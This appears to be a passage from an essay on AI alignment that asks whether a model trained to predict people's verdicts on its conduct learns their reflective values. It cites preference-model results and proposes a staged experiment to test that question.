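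Predicting observers' objections comes closer to knowing their reflective values as the observers become better informed and think more carefully. On Lewis's definition, the verdicts of fully informed observers who had thought everything through would be their values, at least about the AI's own conduct. A regulator with months to study a case is much closer to this ideal than a subscriber glancing at a page, so an AI that must satisfy the regulator has to know more about what people would say on reflection. Most participants in the park missed at least one reversal of their own opinions, which shows how far ordinary observers can be from the ideal.

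### Predicting verdicts without a separate model of values

An AI may not need anything we would recognise as a list of values, even to predict people's verdicts on new cases. A language model is trained on a huge number of verdicts, including complaints, reviews, court judgments and advice to strangers, along with the reasons people gave for them. By learning to continue such texts, it can learn to produce the verdict a given sort of person would probably reach about a new case, without any separate part that stores what people care about.

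An explicit model of people's values doesn't always predict their verdicts well, either. The survey answers that Moore and colleagues collected predicted a person's first choice among three proposals in only about 40% of games, compared with about a third for a random guess. A better survey might have predicted these choices more accurately.

Developers already use systems that predict people's verdicts directly, such as preference models, usually without giving them a list of what the human judges value. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2026 did little to filter out replies that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It was not built to predict regret, and a system trained on later complaints might do better. But the result suggests that a system can score replies well enough for everyday training and still miss what people would come to object to. A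 model of reflective values ought to be better at predicting those objections.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a language model that predicted such regrets, for new cases and new people, would have to contain something that functions as values, whatever its internal parts looked like. That may be true. But even if the shortest program that predicts people's verdicts keeps track of things they care about, such as honesty or money, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that those parts would not be labelled as values. An outsider, or the AI itself, could describe the whole program as a set of habits in people who want nothing, and would need the usual human assumptions to say which parts were values and which were mistakes.

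Researchers could measure how far a system's predictions extend towards reflective values. They could explain an influence to people in stages, first how it worked, then what it was for, then what it had done to them a year later, and ask for a verdict each time. They could then train a system on the early verdicts and test it on the late ones. A system that had learned only what people say when they first discover a trick should make steadily worse predictions as people learned more. If it stayed accurate, even as the researchers added information that people never receive in ordinary life, it would be hard to deny that it had learned something about their values as well as their objections.
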